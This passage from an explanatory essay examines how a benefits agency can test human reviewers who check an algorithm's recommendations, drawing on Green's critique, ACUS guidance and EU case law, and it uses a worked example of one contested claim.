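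The evidence does not show that oversight always fails. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks and from American courts, where judges may have had good reasons to depart from a score. Green himself cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-protection staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also accepts that better design could help, for example by having people make a preliminary decision first. His argument is strongest against assuming, without testing, that oversight works.

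High agreement between reviewers does not answer Green, because reviewers who confirm every recommendation agree perfectly. A better test is whether their overrides correct more mistakes than they introduce. Take the reviewer who saw the system's recommendations for an anchor set of 100 claims, corrected 15 of the 30 wrong ones and overrode two of the 70 right ones. If 4% of live recommendations are wrong, she would do the following in every 1,000 claims:

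- correct 20 of the 40 wrong recommendations
- wrongly override about 27 of the 960 right ones (960 × 2/70)

She would therefore introduce more mistakes than she corrected, as Green would predict. Her overrides would still be worthwhile if the good done by correcting one of the system's mistakes were more than about 1.4 times the harm done by one of her own. The figure of 27 is very uncertain because it comes from only two overrides. The 95% interval runs from about 3 to 95, so the agency would need to test her on many more correct recommendations.

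Even good results would not fully answer Green's objection. A reviewer may correct every inaccurate recommendation from a system that the agency should not be using, for example because it relies on intrusive surveillance. Green would require agencies to justify each system publicly, with evidence that people can oversee it, and obtain democratic approval before using it. Agencies would also have to keep monitoring how staff use the system, since this can change. Regular re-scoring would provide some of the evidence that people can oversee it.

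### Who checks, and which cases

Official advice in the United States is more explicit about consistency. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted Recommendation 2021-10 after receiving the report by Ho, Marcus and Ray. The recommendation advises agencies to assess whether decisions "are consistent across all adjudications of the same type". It is not legally binding, covers adjudication in general, and sets no required level of agreement.

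Ho, Marcus and Ray want quality reviewers to have experience of the work, the respect of the people they check, and the independence to criticise them. These qualities can conflict. An outsider may be more independent but know less about claims, and a colleague who knows the work may be reluctant to criticise a friend. Agencies can use supervisors, separate teams, peers or a combination of them to do the checking. Quality reviewers should not depend for promotion on the people whose decisions they check.

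The Conference sets out four ways to select cases. An agency with few cases can review them all. One with many can sample at random, sample some types more heavily, or target cases with known problems. Oversampling can change reviewers' behaviour. If the benefits agency's reviewers know it mostly checks claims from the self-employed, they may take more care with those and less with the rest.

Selecting cases is also the part of checking that most easily threatens reviewers' independence. The Social Security Administration's appeals body samples decisions by issue and fact, but not by judge or office. This avoids singling out generous judges, which the agency did in the early 1980s. A federal court criticised that programme in 1984 for its "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates". The agency still runs "focused reviews" of individual judges to check whether they are applying a policy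 correctly, but only after they have made their decisions.

American law also forbids agencies from rating the job performance of administrative law judges. For adjudicators in general, the Conference advises agencies not to use quality data in ways that could improperly influence decisions or personnel matters. Ho, Marcus and Ray base their advice mainly on the experience of a few agencies, especially Social Security, where Ray used to work. They acknowledge that researchers still need to compare the designs rigorously.

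### Consistency and individual judgement

Ho, Marcus and Ray cite two judges in the same Social Security office who dealt with the same population of claimants, yet one granted 89% of claims and the other 19%. A system in which so much may depend on which judge a disabled person gets is hard to defend, and such differences can weaken public confidence. But Ho, Marcus and Ray also say that inconsistency is not in itself a sign of poor decisions, because some variation is unavoidable when adjudicators are independent and the facts are complicated.

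The case for individual judgement is that no rule can anticipate everyone's circumstances. Green describes a dilemma for officials such as social workers and judges, who must treat everyone equally but also respond to each person's situation. In *Gallaher* (2018), a case about competition fines, the UK Supreme Court said consistency was generally desirable but not an absolute rule.

Part of the conflict disappears when two reviewers decide the same file. A claimant's circumstances can justify treating her differently from someone else, but they cannot explain why one reviewer would pay her and another would not, so that difference comes from the reviewers. Individual judgement is therefore a better defence of different hold rates on different claims than of disagreement in a blind re-score.

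Two careful reviewers can reach different conclusions about whether a handwritten note is convincing, and pressure to agree may lead them to rely on whatever evidence is easiest to judge the same way. If they learn that everyone agrees about the size of an income gap but not about a claimant's explanation for it, they may stop considering explanations. They would then agree more often but make worse decisions. An agency can reduce this risk by asking for reasons when reviewers disagree and by leaving some disagreements unresolved while it works out what the rule should be.

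The agency's reviewers are also less entitled to independence than judges are. They apply the agency's policy, and the agency may tell them what "reasonable doubt" means, but it should not tell them how to decide a particular claim in order to meet a target for holds.

### One contested claim

Suppose the cleaner claims again in October. Her employer has again paid some overtime late, which leaves £60 unexplained. The reviewer who paid her in the spring now holds the claim, and the cleaner objects. An outsider could check the decision from a file like this:

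| Record | Entry | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rule version | Unchanged since January: hold if there is "reasonable doubt about income" | Whether £60 creates reasonable doubt |
| System output | Version 4 of the model found a £380 gap and recommended a hold | Whether this swayed the reviewer |
| Reviewer | Her staff number, and a log showing the payslips open for six minutes | Whether she read them |
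| Reasons | "£320 is late overtime, £60 unexplained" | Whether this was what decided her |
| Re-score results | Two colleagues, working blind, both paid | Whether they were right |
| Breaches and actions | Her agreement with the expert fell below 85% in September, so the agency took the next sample early | Whether this hold was a mistake |

The file shows that a rule change did not cause the cleaner's different result this time. It also shows that a person had the relevant evidence open and gave a reason specific to the claim. That reason may be the most useful entry for the cleaner because she can answer it, for example by sending the receipt if the £60 was a refund of bus fares.

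The file shows only one reversal on a borderline claim, which does not prove that the reviewer has drifted. The colleagues' decisions are weaker evidence than they look, because even if only 40% of competent reviewers would pay this claim, two chosen at random would both pay it 16% of the time.

The cleaner does not need to prove drift. Whoever hears her objection has to decide whether £60 creates reasonable doubt, and can do so without knowing about the reviewer's other decisions. The September warning is a reason to look at her claim again, but not to decide it in her favour. Further evidence of drift might lead the agency to reopen other claims from the same period.

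The Conference recommends recording who worked on a case, its procedural history, the issues and how the agency resolved them. Social Security staff went further and gave codes to 156 kinds of error so that they could count them. The benefits agency could not count its errors by kind from a column of entries that all read "gap explained". It should also add corrections as new, dated entries, because an outsider cannot check a file if staff have overwritten the original decision.

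Ho, Marcus and Ray recommend publishing decisions and review results without identifying details, so that outsiders can test an agency's claim to be 95% accurate. If the agency has only six reviewers, anyone who knows the office could still identify them with the names removed. The agency could instead publish results for the whole team and let an independent auditor see the rest in confidence.

### What to tell claimants and staff

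A claimant needs an explanation she can use. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula was not enough. The EDPS also wants explanations that let people understand, review and challenge a decision. For the cleaner, this means telling her that the system recommended a hold, that a reviewer confirmed it, and that the reason was an unexplained £60.

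Whether she should also see the re-score results is less obvious. In *Nowak* (2017), the same court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, and the colleagues' decisions on her claim are similar. Disclosure would also be fairer. An agency can keep a re-score secret while it measures its reviewers, but once two colleagues have independently said that it should pay her, it should have someone promptly review the hold rather than leave her waiting for her rent to protect the experiment. If the re-score had gone against her, one colleague's opinion would be a poor reason to stop a payment.

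The cleaner has less need to see the reviewer's overall agreement rate. That figure is also personal data about the reviewer, and it has a wide margin of error. An appeal body or auditor can interpret it more safely.

All of this is workplace monitoring, so the agency should tell reviewers in advance that some files are repeats, what it records, who sees the results and how long it keeps them. It should also make clear that overriding the system's recommendation will not in itself count against them. The EDPS warns that people cannot exercise real authority over a system if they fear the consequences of overriding it.

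Using AI to judge the reviewers would raise further legal questions because, according to Mondaq, the EU AI Act's high-risk category includes systems for monitoring employees and evaluating their performance. A manager who calculates kappa in a spreadsheet is probably not using such a system, but one who uses an AI tool to rank reviewers by their past decisions might be. If so, the manager would need competent people to oversee that tool as well.
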